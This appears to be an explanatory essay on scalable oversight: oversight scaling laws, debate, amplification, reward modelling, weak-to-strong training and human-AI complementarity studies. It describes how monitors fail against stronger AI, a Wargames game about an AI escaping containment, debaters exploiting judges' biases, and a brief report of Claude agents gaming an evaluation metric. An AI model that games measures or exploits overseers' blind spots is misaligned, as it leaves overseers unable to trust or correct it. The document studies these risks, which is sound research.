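Below g₁, a player is too weak to play at all, like a toddler at chess. Between g₁ and g₂, each point of general ability adds α points of skill at the game. Above g₂, more general ability adds no skill. For example, two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, however intelligent they are. The researchers first tried this curve on a simple counting game, in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running total and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models' results showed plateaus below g₁ and above g₂.

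General ability was measured using scores from Arena, a website formerly called LMArena. *What is LMArena actually measuring?* explains that a user enters a question, sees answers from two unlabelled models and votes for the better one. Arena then ranks the models using Elo ratings based on their wins.

In Mafia, one of the four oversight games, five villagers try to identify a hidden opponent among them. In Debate, a judge reads two models' arguments for opposite answers and decides which answer is right. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects programs that another model may have tampered with. In Wargames, a monitor tries to contain a fictional company's AI for five simulated months, and a third model decides whether it escaped.

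### Chains of overseers

Engels and colleagues also calculated how well a chain of overseers would work. In each link, a trusted system oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer in the next link. They divided the total gap in general ability into n equal steps. Every step has to succeed, so the probability for the whole chain is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Adding links to a chain of overseers narrows the gap between each overseer and the AI it oversees, but it also gives the chain more places to fail. Which effect is larger depends on whether the oversight game favours the overseer.

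Illustration 3 compares a single overseer with a chain of four. The AI is 800 points ahead of the single overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in the game for either side. The game favours overseers, so an overseer with the same general ability as the AI would be 400 points ahead in skill. The single overseer is therefore 400 points behind and wins 9 per cent of the time. If the gap is divided into four links of 200 points, the overseer in each link is 200 points ahead in skill and wins 76 per cent of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 33 per cent of the time. If the game did not favour overseers, the single overseer would succeed 1 per cent of the time and the chain 0.3 per cent.

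Engels and colleagues prove that a single oversight step works better than a chain of them when neither side has an advantage and both gain equally from general ability. Chains therefore increase an advantage the overseer already has. Their estimates for a gap of 400 points in general ability assume the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Overseen AI's skill as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
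|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Roughly flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster than the AI's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Roughly flat | 9.4% |

A judge who picked sides at random in Debate would be right half the time, so the result for that game is worse than it looks. Random players almost never win the other three games. The estimates fall further as the gap grows. A shorter online version of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* puts success near zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, although in Debate it cannot fall much below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

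The estimates are extrapolated from models whose Arena scores ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of only 274 points. The calculation assumes that the fitted lines do not level off beyond that range. It also treats the links as independent, though an error in one link could make errors in later links more likely. The researchers told the models to act as adversaries, which may be a poor guide to how a model with bad goals of its own would play.

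Researchers may now be able to test a 400-point gap directly. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on the weekly rankings, gives the top Arena score in late November 2026 as 1527. That is 424 points above the weakest model in the experiments, if scores from different years are comparable.

### Where people would be on the scale

The 14 players that Engels and colleagues rated are all language models. People have no Arena scores because they vote in Arena rather than compete, so nobody can say how many points separate a programmer who approves AI-written code from the system that writes it. The experiments support premise 3 for pairs of AI systems, since oversight became less reliable as the overseer got weaker relative to the system it oversaw. They give no evidence about how much a person's skill at oversight would rise with general ability.

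A human overseer would probably need a separate rating for each task too, and she might not know her own ratings. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents, and their success at finding defects varied substantially from task to task while their confidence stayed flat.

### Letting the overseer improve

The same formula can show what enhancement would do, whatever the overseer's actual rating.

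*Illustration 4: an overseer who gains 200 points.* An AI is 400 points ahead of its overseer at some task, so she wins 9 per cent of the time. Enhancement adds 200 points to her skill, which raises her win rate to 24 per cent. But the AI gains 200 points a year, so after one year the gap is 400 points again and her win rate is back to 9 per cent.

The table compares this one-off gain with gains that continue every year. In every case, the overseer starts 400 points behind the AI, and the AI gains 200 points a year.

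| Years since the start | No gain | One-off gain of 200 | 100 a year | 200 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 24% | 9% | 9% |
| 1 | 3% | 9% | 5% | 9% |
| 2 | 1% | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 9% |

**A one-off gain** in the overseer's ability, such as from niplav's brain implants, delays the conclusion of the gap argument but does not refute it. With ability measured in Elo points, the delay in years is the gain divided by the AI's yearly progress, or one year in the illustration. The IQ objection is right about such gains, except that it ignores the period before AI has moved far ahead.

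The gain helps most in that earlier period. Any gain of 200 points multiplies the overseer's odds of winning by about 3.2, but this makes little difference when the odds are very small. It raises the chance of winning from 1 to 3 per cent for an overseer who is 800 points behind the AI, and from 50 to 76 per cent for one who is level with it. If she is still 400 points ahead, her chance of failure falls from 9 to 3 per cent. Engels and colleagues suggest treating oversight as a series of rounds in which a single failure is permanent. An overseer with a constant lead of 400 points has an even chance of lasting about seven rounds, and with the extra 200 points, about 22.

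A one-off gain can also shorten a chain. If the person at the start of the chain in Illustration 3 gained 200 points of general ability, the chain would need only three links instead of four, and its probability of success would rise from 33 to 44 per cent. This would help even if she were still less capable than the final AI.

**A continuing gain** challenges premise 2 itself. An overseer who improves half as fast as the AI still falls behind, but she takes twice as long as a fixed overseer to fall behind by a given amount. If she improves as fast as the AI, the gap and her success rate stay the same. The timing of the gain therefore matters, because a success rate that has already fallen to 9 per cent would stay there. To narrow the gap, she would have to improve faster than the AI.

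It is hard to say how much improvement that would take, because the 200 points a year is only an assumption. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the top Arena score in March 2026 as 1,503, only 24 points below the figure for November. But Arena scores reflect which answers people prefer, and AI may have improved in ways that voters do not notice or reward. The best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. An overseer would have to match continuing gains of this kind, though Epoch's points are not Elo points.

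With a steeper slope, each point of general ability adds more skill at the task. If an overseer gained two points of skill for each point of general ability, and the AI gained one, she could keep the gap constant while her general ability grew only half as fast as the AI's. A steep slope doesn't help an overseer whose general ability stays fixed. With a slope of 0.1, the same 200 points of general ability would raise an overseer's success rate only from 9 to 10 per cent. The overseer's nearly flat line in Backdoor Code suggests that general enhancement might help little with that kind of work. Better testing tools, which improve skill at the task directly, might help more.

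The conclusion also depends on the AI's slope. In Debate and Wargames, the overseen models gained little or no skill as their general ability rose. If that held for more capable models, AI could keep advancing without making a fixed overseer any less successful, and the conclusion would not follow for those tasks. However, a flat slope would only keep oversight from getting worse, and its estimated success rate in Wargames was only 9.4 per cent.

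A **saturated task** is one where more general ability no longer improves performance. If the overseer already performs the task as well as anyone can, enhancing her doesn't help. If the AI has reached its best possible performance but the overseer can still improve, a one-off gain for her narrows the gap permanently, because the AI's further progress can't widen it again on that task. The gap argument therefore fails for tasks where both sides can perform perfectly and perfect performance is all the overseer needs. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a careful adult can draw against any superintelligence. Some narrow programming checks may be like this, such as whether a function sorts a list correctly, but judging a plan for the next decade of AI research probably is not.

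The IQ objection is most convincing on the lower plateau. If overseeing a superintelligence requires some minimum ability, and both ordinary and enhanced people are below it, then raising IQ from 100 to 200 doesn't improve oversight. The same increase would matter if it took people past the minimum. Nobody knows whether real oversight has such a minimum or how high it is.

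## The human judge in scalable oversight schemes

Unlike the all-AI chains of overseers in the last section, most proposals for scalable oversight include a person, usually at a step small enough for her to do herself. They give her more or better assistants, or have her listen to arguments between systems far more capable than she is. These proposals reject the fixed-system reading of the fixed-human assumption but keep the fixed-biology reading, and most also expect her unaided skill to stay the same.

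### Splitting a question into smaller ones

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification for tasks that nobody can judge directly, such as designing a city's transit system. A person, H, works with several copies of the current model, X:

1. H receives a question and writes subquestions that would help her answer it.
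2. Copies of X answer the subquestions.
3. H combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train X to give that answer directly.
5. H repeats the process with the improved X, whose better answers let her tackle harder questions.

At first X answers at random, so H effectively works alone. Later she mostly coordinates. The scheme needs her because no outside measure defines a good transit system. The standard is how she weighs cost against reliability, and X is supposed to learn this along with everything else.

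Because the human judge's time is expensive, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers. In the experiments, a hard-coded algorithm replaced the human and split up five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The main model learned to solve them with between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to that algorithm, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked examples. Christiano and colleagues point out that this leaves open whether people can split up real problems.

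Christiano's idealised version of amplification is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). Suppose a person has a machine that answers any question exactly as she would if she had the machine. When she uses it, she is in effect consulting a copy of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on. The system gains ability only by adding copies, all with the same brain and the same training. Some writers also use HCH to define what a person's considered judgment would be.

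*Illustration 5: a small error rate in a large tree.* The programmer splits a question into three parts, her copies split each part into three again, and so on for five levels. This takes 364 copies, including the first. Suppose the copies make mistakes independently and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. The final answer is then right 3 per cent of the time if each copy errs 1 per cent of the time, and 69 per cent of the time if each errs 0.1 per cent of the time.

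Real trees could tolerate more errors, because copies can check each other's work. But copies of one person would not err independently. If the programmer wrongly believes that a library function is safe, all 364 copies of her believe it too. Adding more copies would not help, but correcting her belief would remove the error from all of them. Improving H could therefore matter a great deal, but only after developers had collected new decisions from her and retrained the model that imitates her.

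Amplification also needs H to contribute enough that she and several copies of X do at least slightly better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues expect that a sophisticated enough X might take over even the choice of subquestions. A person whose ability kept rising would keep contributing for longer than one whose ability stayed fixed.

### Using one model to judge the next

A reward model predicts how a user would rate an AI system's behaviour. Developers train it on the user's ratings, then train the system to earn high scores from it. This fails when an unaided human cannot tell whether the behaviour was good. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for such cases in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). The user trains a first agent on tasks she can judge alone. That agent helps her judge a second agent on a harder task, the second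 helps her judge a third, and so on.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take too long, so other agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose. Each task is easier than writing the novel, and the user can train an agent for each in the same way. The scheme relies on evaluation being easier than production at every level.

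As the levels increase, the user leaves more of the details of the evaluation to the agents. Her ability may matter just as much, because she has to make sure that the evaluation covers everything she cares about. An agent can do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the list of aspects and another could look for omissions. They leave open whether mistakes grow from level to level or die out. If they grow, a better judge is most valuable at the first level, where she works alone and her mistakes affect every later evaluation.

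### Judging an argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems compete to convince a human judge. Both see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge then picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from code review that could involve the programmer. One system submits a large change, and the other says that a function in it returns a wrong value. The first traces through the function to defend it, and the second disputes one step, a call to a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the production system runs a different version. The programmer can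 then settle the dispute by looking up the version, without reading the rest of the change.

Irving and colleagues tested a miniature version with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that they trained and then froze. It saw only a few pixels of each digit, while the two debaters saw the whole image and chose which pixels to reveal. With six random pixels, the judge identified the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time, and with debate the honest side won 88.9 per cent of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent. Dropping from six pixels to four therefore lowered the judge's accuracy on its own by 11 points, but lowered the honest side's win rate by less than 4. Debate made up for much of the judge's weakness in this test, but the debaters couldn't lie about the pixels, as they could about most other things.

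The original protocol has a serious flaw, the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into parts so that one part must be wrong but neither debater can find it. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says none contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, can quickly check that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor could take longer than anyone has, so he can't say which range is wrong and he loses.

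*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoided this problem but required the debaters to write out a complete argument that a person could check. For the programmer's system, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. The 2025 protocol restores the short debate and changes the roles. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. Bob only has to be suitably unsure about where the flaw is; he doesn't have to find it. A person judges only in the last round.

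However, Alice can be sure of winning only with *stable* arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims change the conclusion only slightly. A claim that most studies of a drug found a benefit can be stable because a few bad studies wouldn't overturn it, whereas a long mathematical proof usually isn't, because one false step invalidates it. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability after the researchers found an error in their main theorem.

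A better judge could reduce the number of debates that developers must run to get a useful training signal from this protocol. That number grows in proportion to ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to its subclaims. If ρ is 4 and the debate needs five rounds to reach a claim that the judge can settle, developers must run about 1,000 debates, ignoring constants. If the judge could settle larger claims, so that three rounds were enough, they would need about 64.

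Other variants change the debaters but not the judge. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes one in which each debater can inspect the other's internal workings and show the judge what it finds. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) drops the second debater and has a single system prove its answers interactively.

### What a faster judge could check

To work out how much debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program, H, that runs in *polynomial time*. This means its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. They assumed the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The questions H can settle then depend on the length of the debate.

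| The judge's task | Formula | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer question q alone | H(q) | P |
| Check one proposed answer | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Check an answer and one objection | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Judge a debate of polynomial length | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE |

The symbol ∃x means Alice can find some statement x, and ∀y means the result holds whatever Bob replies. PSPACE contains every question a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than P, so the judge can settle questions she could never answer herself.

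Making the judge faster by any constant factor does not change the class of checkable questions. If she becomes ten times faster, a check that took time n² now takes n²/10, which is still polynomial. Even a judge who could answer every PSPACE question alone would not enlarge the class, because a computer could work through all her possible debates with polynomial memory.

This doesn't make speed worthless, since a real judge has a deadline.

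*Illustration 6: a judge who becomes ten times faster.* A judge has just enough time to check questions of length 100. The table shows the longest question she could check in the same time if she worked ten times faster.

| How her work grows with length n | Longest question before | Longest question after |
|---|---|---|
| n | 100 | 1,000 |
| n² | 100 | 316 |
| n³ | 100 | 215 |
| 2ⁿ (not polynomial) | 100 | 103 |

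Faster judges can handle more questions, and they gain most where the judge's work grows slowly with the size of the problem. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which it grows very slowly. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of s elementary steps, she has to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. Most of these bits tell her which step Bob means, and the last three let her check it. A million steps require about 23 bits. If she could read 46 bits, the same method would cover almost 9 trillion steps, and the limit would be how many steps the debaters could write out.

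The judge in a debate has so little to read that her reading speed is unlikely to limit the method. It matters more whether she can check the final step at all. Irving and colleagues argue that above some threshold of judge performance, only the debaters' ability limits debate, and they regard it as an open question whether people are above it. They imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters can narrow their dispute to a single inference, but she may not understand many of the terms in it. An improvement that took her past the threshold would help more than any increase in reading speed.

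They also don't assume that judges' skill is fixed. Their remedies for poor judging include majority votes, extra weight for better judges, and training. Their proposal needs only the fixed-biology reading, and it would work at least as well if that were false too.

### Mistakes that the proofs assume away

The proofs assume that the judge's verdict on the final small claim is correct. If she is wrong, the effect depends on the kind of mistake.

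*Illustration 7: random and systematic mistakes.* Eleven judges each judge 70 per cent of final claims correctly. If their mistakes are random and independent, a majority vote is right 92 per cent of the time. If they share misconceptions and so are all wrong about the same claims, the vote is right 70 per cent of the time.

Faster judges could vote more often, which would further reduce random mistakes but not the mistakes that judges share. Training could make those shared mistakes more common, because debaters who learn what the judges get wrong can steer debates towards it. The success rate may then fall well below 70 per cent.

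Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests a partial defence. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. The protocol lets Bob overrule the human judge on any set of questions up to that size, so Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any human errors within that limit.

The value of ε depends on which questions it is measured over. People may be wrong on only 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters ask them strange questions that fall mostly within that 1 per cent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the same problem for AI systems that do safety research. Training pushes their mistakes towards the ones that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Reducing a judge's error rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent might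 therefore help much less than expected if debaters could still find the remaining 1 per cent.

A commenter asked Irving how anyone could measure ε for questions without known answers. One reply suggested comparing ordinary judgments with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time. Augmented overseers could provide a similar comparison. Even if there were too few of them to judge many debates, they could show where other judges go wrong, provided they didn't share the same biases.

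There is now direct evidence of such biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about the culprit in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to stick in the judge's mind. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side using them, whether or not it was right. The study was too small to establish an effect for any one trick. Liu and colleagues also discarded any debate whose tricks swayed none of six language models, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. Honest debaters could use the same tricks, but then training would reward both sides for rhetoric.

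Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in oversight. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes the subtler mistake of treating correlated evidence as independent. If ten AI-written reports agree because the same misleading training data caused the same error in all of them, a judge who counts them as ten separate confirmations will be far too confident. Neither debate nor recursive reward modelling has a good solution to this problem.

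These problems also apply to the UK AI Security Institute's draft argument for relying on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) bases the argument on four claims: that the AI has become good at debating, that this skill means it is mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that the setting it is used in can tolerate some errors. The second claim fails if judges reliably reward certain falsehoods.

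Whether enhancement helps debate depends on what it enhances. Doubling a judge's speed leaves every bias in place, but correcting one shared misconception can change which answer wins. Greater intelligence may make judges both faster and somewhat less biased. Irving and colleagues cite research in which cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted how well people resisted *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an argument because they already agree with its conclusion.

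### A weak model in place of the person

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, took the fixed-human assumption further than any of these schemes. They wanted to know what happens when people supervise AI that is more capable than they are. Since no such AI was available, the OpenAI team replaced the person with a weaker model. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to find its ceiling. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

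PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak supervisor's score, S is the score of the strong model that learned from it, and C is the ceiling. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it reached the ceiling despite the supervisor's mistakes. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap between W and C when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. An extra training term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own answers raised this to nearly 80 per cent. Results were much poorer when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the closest of the tested tasks to real oversight.

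The supervisor in this experiment is more limited than any human judge. It labels the examples once, and it can't ask the student a question, look anything up or learn from its mistakes. Rearranging the formula shows what a better one would add:

S = W + PGR × (C − W)

*Illustration 8: a better supervisor.* The supervisor scores 60 and the ceiling is 90. At a PGR of 0.5, the student scores 75, and raising the supervisor's score to 70 raises the student's to 80. At a PGR of 0.8, the same improvement raises the student's score only from 84 to 86.

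If PGR stays constant, each point the supervisor gains raises the student's score by 1 − PGR points. Better training methods therefore make better supervisors less valuable, and at a PGR of 1 the supervisor's ability wouldn't matter. That conclusion holds only if people's mistakes resemble those of small models, and Burns and colleagues doubt that they do. Future models will probably be very good at predicting human behaviour, so a student may learn a person's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 learned a small model's.

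PGR has since become a target for automated research. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, two of the company's researchers spent seven days improving weak-to-strong methods on small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain disappeared in production. Anthropic also found the agents gaming the measure in ways it had not anticipated, and concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is shifting to designing evaluations. If so, more capable people would help most by choosing what to measure.

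### Testing non-experts against experts

The experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people answered hard questions with help from an unreliable chatbot, used a design called *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. One of Cotra's examples is getting good medical advice from a language model without involving a clinician.

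The non-experts try to make the model do the task reliably. They can use the model however they like, but they can't consult experts or anything that experts have written. When they think they have succeeded, the experts check the result. The researchers then refine the technique and start again. They hope to find a technique that works on the first try without the experts' check, because nobody will be able to provide that check once AI surpasses the experts too. Bowman and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts.

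This design needs a judge who lacks some knowledge or skill the task requires, so if people improved, researchers would have to find harder tasks. With a small change, the same design could measure the benefit of having better judges. The experts could use the same technique with the same model, and researchers could compare their results with the non-experts'. If the two groups did equally well, more expertise would not help with that task. If the experts did much better, that would be a reason to expect gains from augmenting an overseer, at least if the augmentation gave her something like expertise.

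### Which schemes are in use

Among scalable oversight schemes, AI criticism of code is the closest to routine use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes a model that reviews every internal code change at OpenAI. More than 80 per cent of developers' reactions to it were positive, which shows that they like its comments but doesn't measure how many bugs it misses. The reviewer is part of the same Codex model that generates code, so the two may well have the same blind spots. There is also no second system to respond to its criticisms.

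In tests on code and logic problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message, and that removing the later rebuttals barely changed the judge's accuracy. Rebuttals might still matter in training, where a critic that nobody can answer could learn to make things up.

Fuller versions of debate are used to check data. Scale AI's *Building autoraters for expert level reasoning data* describes a system in which models debate whether answers to difficult problems are correct, alongside human reviewers. In the company's most advanced dataset, the system caught 82 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 23 per cent for a single model.

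*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* notes that there is little public work on using debate to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained models this way, but with an AI judge. They consider human judges hopelessly impractical for tasks where one attempt can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They expect current AI systems to judge the next generation during training. In 2018, Irving and colleagues foresaw a milder version of this, in which a model would learn to predict the human judge's verdicts and judge most debates in her place.

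If AI judges replace human judges, a person who can judge debates ten times faster adds little, because she will rarely judge any. Someone still has to find out whether the AI judge rewards the right things. That work is slow and open-ended, and a mistake in it affects every debate the AI judge decides.

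## How well people oversee AI with AI help

If AI systems can judge other AI systems, a human judge is useful only when she improves on what they would decide without her. A human and an AI show *complementarity* when they judge better together than either does alone. Studies of AI assistance often test only whether people do better with the AI than without it, which is an easier standard to meet.

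*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's by 0.54 standard deviations. One team tested people on several tasks with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People classified 81 per cent of bird photographs correctly alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They were right about fake hotel reviews only 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which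 was still less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI.

This is discouraging for scalable oversight, which is meant for tasks where the AI is better than the person overseeing it. However, in more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, and there are other ways to combine human and AI judgments.

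### Assisting the rater or routing the item

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe two methods. In *rater assistance*, an AI points out flaws or does part of the checking, and a person gives the verdict. The programmer would read a model's comments on every change before approving it. In *hybridisation*, or routing, the person and the AI judge separately, and the system uses one verdict for each item, usually the AI's if it is confident and the person's if it is not. The model would approve the changes it was confident about, and the programmer would review the rest by herself.

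In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on fact-checking. They used 1,918 sentences, each reliably labelled as accurate or inaccurate, from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users. Their AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as a measure of confidence. In the first round, 475 paid online workers checked the same sentences without help.

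The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time. Individual people were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and majority votes among them 80.6 per cent. Jain and colleagues then used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and the human majority otherwise. This raised accuracy to 89.3 per cent, even though the people were less accurate than the AI overall. The gain over the AI alone is:

gain = f × (h_f − a_f)

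Here f is the share of items that go to people, and h_f and a_f are the accuracy of the people and the AI on those items. The rule sent 280 sentences, or 14.6 per cent, to people. The people were right on 71.3 per cent of these and the AI on 60.5 per cent, so the gain was 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points. The people only had to be more accurate than the AI on the items where it was unsure, and its confidence identified those items well enough.

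The 89.3 per cent figure is probably slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on.

### Evidence without a verdict

After routing, the AI is less accurate than the people it is helping, which changes what its help has to do. Jain and colleagues tried nine kinds of help on the difficult sentences, each with a separate group of people. Unaided individuals were right on 69.3 per cent of the 280 sentences. People shown the AI's search results and the passages it had quoted, without its reasoning or verdict, were right on 73.3 per cent. None of the other kinds of help produced a statistically significant improvement.

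When people were also shown the AI's reasoning and verdict, and the verdict was right, they answered correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent without help. But when the verdict was wrong, they showed *over-reliance*, which means accepting an AI's answer when one's own judgment would have been better. They then did significantly worse than people who had no help, and these losses roughly cancelled out the gains.

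Showing people only the AI's evidence, without its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the verdict was right and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. This may be because an AI can find the right web page but draw the wrong conclusion from it, so people who see only the page can judge it for themselves.

Jain and colleagues also tried a simple form of debate, in which people read the AI's case for each answer. It caused no over-reliance, but it didn't improve accuracy either. The model hadn't been trained to argue both sides, and people had to read twice as much text as in any other condition, so the result is weak evidence against debate.

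The evidence condition was repeated with more people to get enough votes for a majority on each sentence. These majorities were right on 84.5 per cent of the difficult sentences, and using their answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent.

Practice may account for some of that last gain, because the repeat was open to people who had taken part before, while the 89.3 per cent came from the first round. In a later round, unaided individuals were right on 82.7 per cent of all sentences, up from 75.1, and routing to their majority votes gave 90.3 per cent without any assistance. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing people the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than giving them no help. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target" for this reason. The result also counts against the fixed-skill reading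 of the fixed-human assumption, because people got better at checking facts while their biology and the AI stayed the same. Longer studies are needed to test for the opposite effect, in which people lose skill after relying on AI for months.

Showing people an AI's verdict may do less harm when they can check it quickly. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed debt-collection cases in which the defendant had not responded. Such cases average 55 pages, and court staff in Los Angeles have about four minutes for each. An AI assistant recommended a finding on each legal requirement and highlighted the passages it relied on. Students with the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster, and the gains were largest where the evidence was hardest to find.

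### Losing the corrections

Fact-checking suits routing because the AI's confidence helps predict whether it is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,886 questions from a wider range of tasks, including science, long documents and detecting deception. On the questions used to test routing, the AI alone was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the best routing rule 69.3 per cent, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions. In the deception tasks, the AI's confidence predicted its mistakes no better than chance.

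Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's 37.7. The rise was 17.4 points on questions the AI got right but only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller rise could be chance. The gain came mostly from people accepting correct answers, with little sign that they caught more errors.

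Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found that AI help can make people catch fewer errors. They gathered 3,957 items from eight datasets, most of them about judgments an overseer of AI might have to make, such as whether a household robot should refuse an instruction or whether an AI's report was deceptive. They recruited 416 online workers and took the most common answer among three of them for each item.

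Unaided people were right on 62.5 per cent of the items and the AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 65.3 per cent. They made quite different mistakes. On one group of robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. A perfect router, which picks the right answer whenever either has it, would score 78.0 per cent.

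Shi and colleagues then tested two kinds of help. With *candidate answers*, Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. With *subquestions*, a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, split the task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table compares people with and without each kind of help. The last two columns separate the results by whether the helping model had answered the item correctly on its own.

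| Kind of help | People's overall accuracy | People's accuracy where the AI was right | People's accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | Up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Subquestions (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | Up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

*Illustration 9.* Out of 1,000 items, Sonnet gets 653 right and 347 wrong. Unaided people get 36.7 per cent of those 347 right, or about 127. People who see Sonnet's candidate answers get 20.6 per cent of them right, or about 71.

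| | Right where the AI was right (653) | Right where the AI was wrong (347) | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| Assisted people | 546 | 71 | 617 |

The total hardly changes, but 56 of the 127 corrections are lost. Perfect routing between Sonnet and unaided people would get 780 items right, compared with 724 for perfect routing between Sonnet and assisted people.

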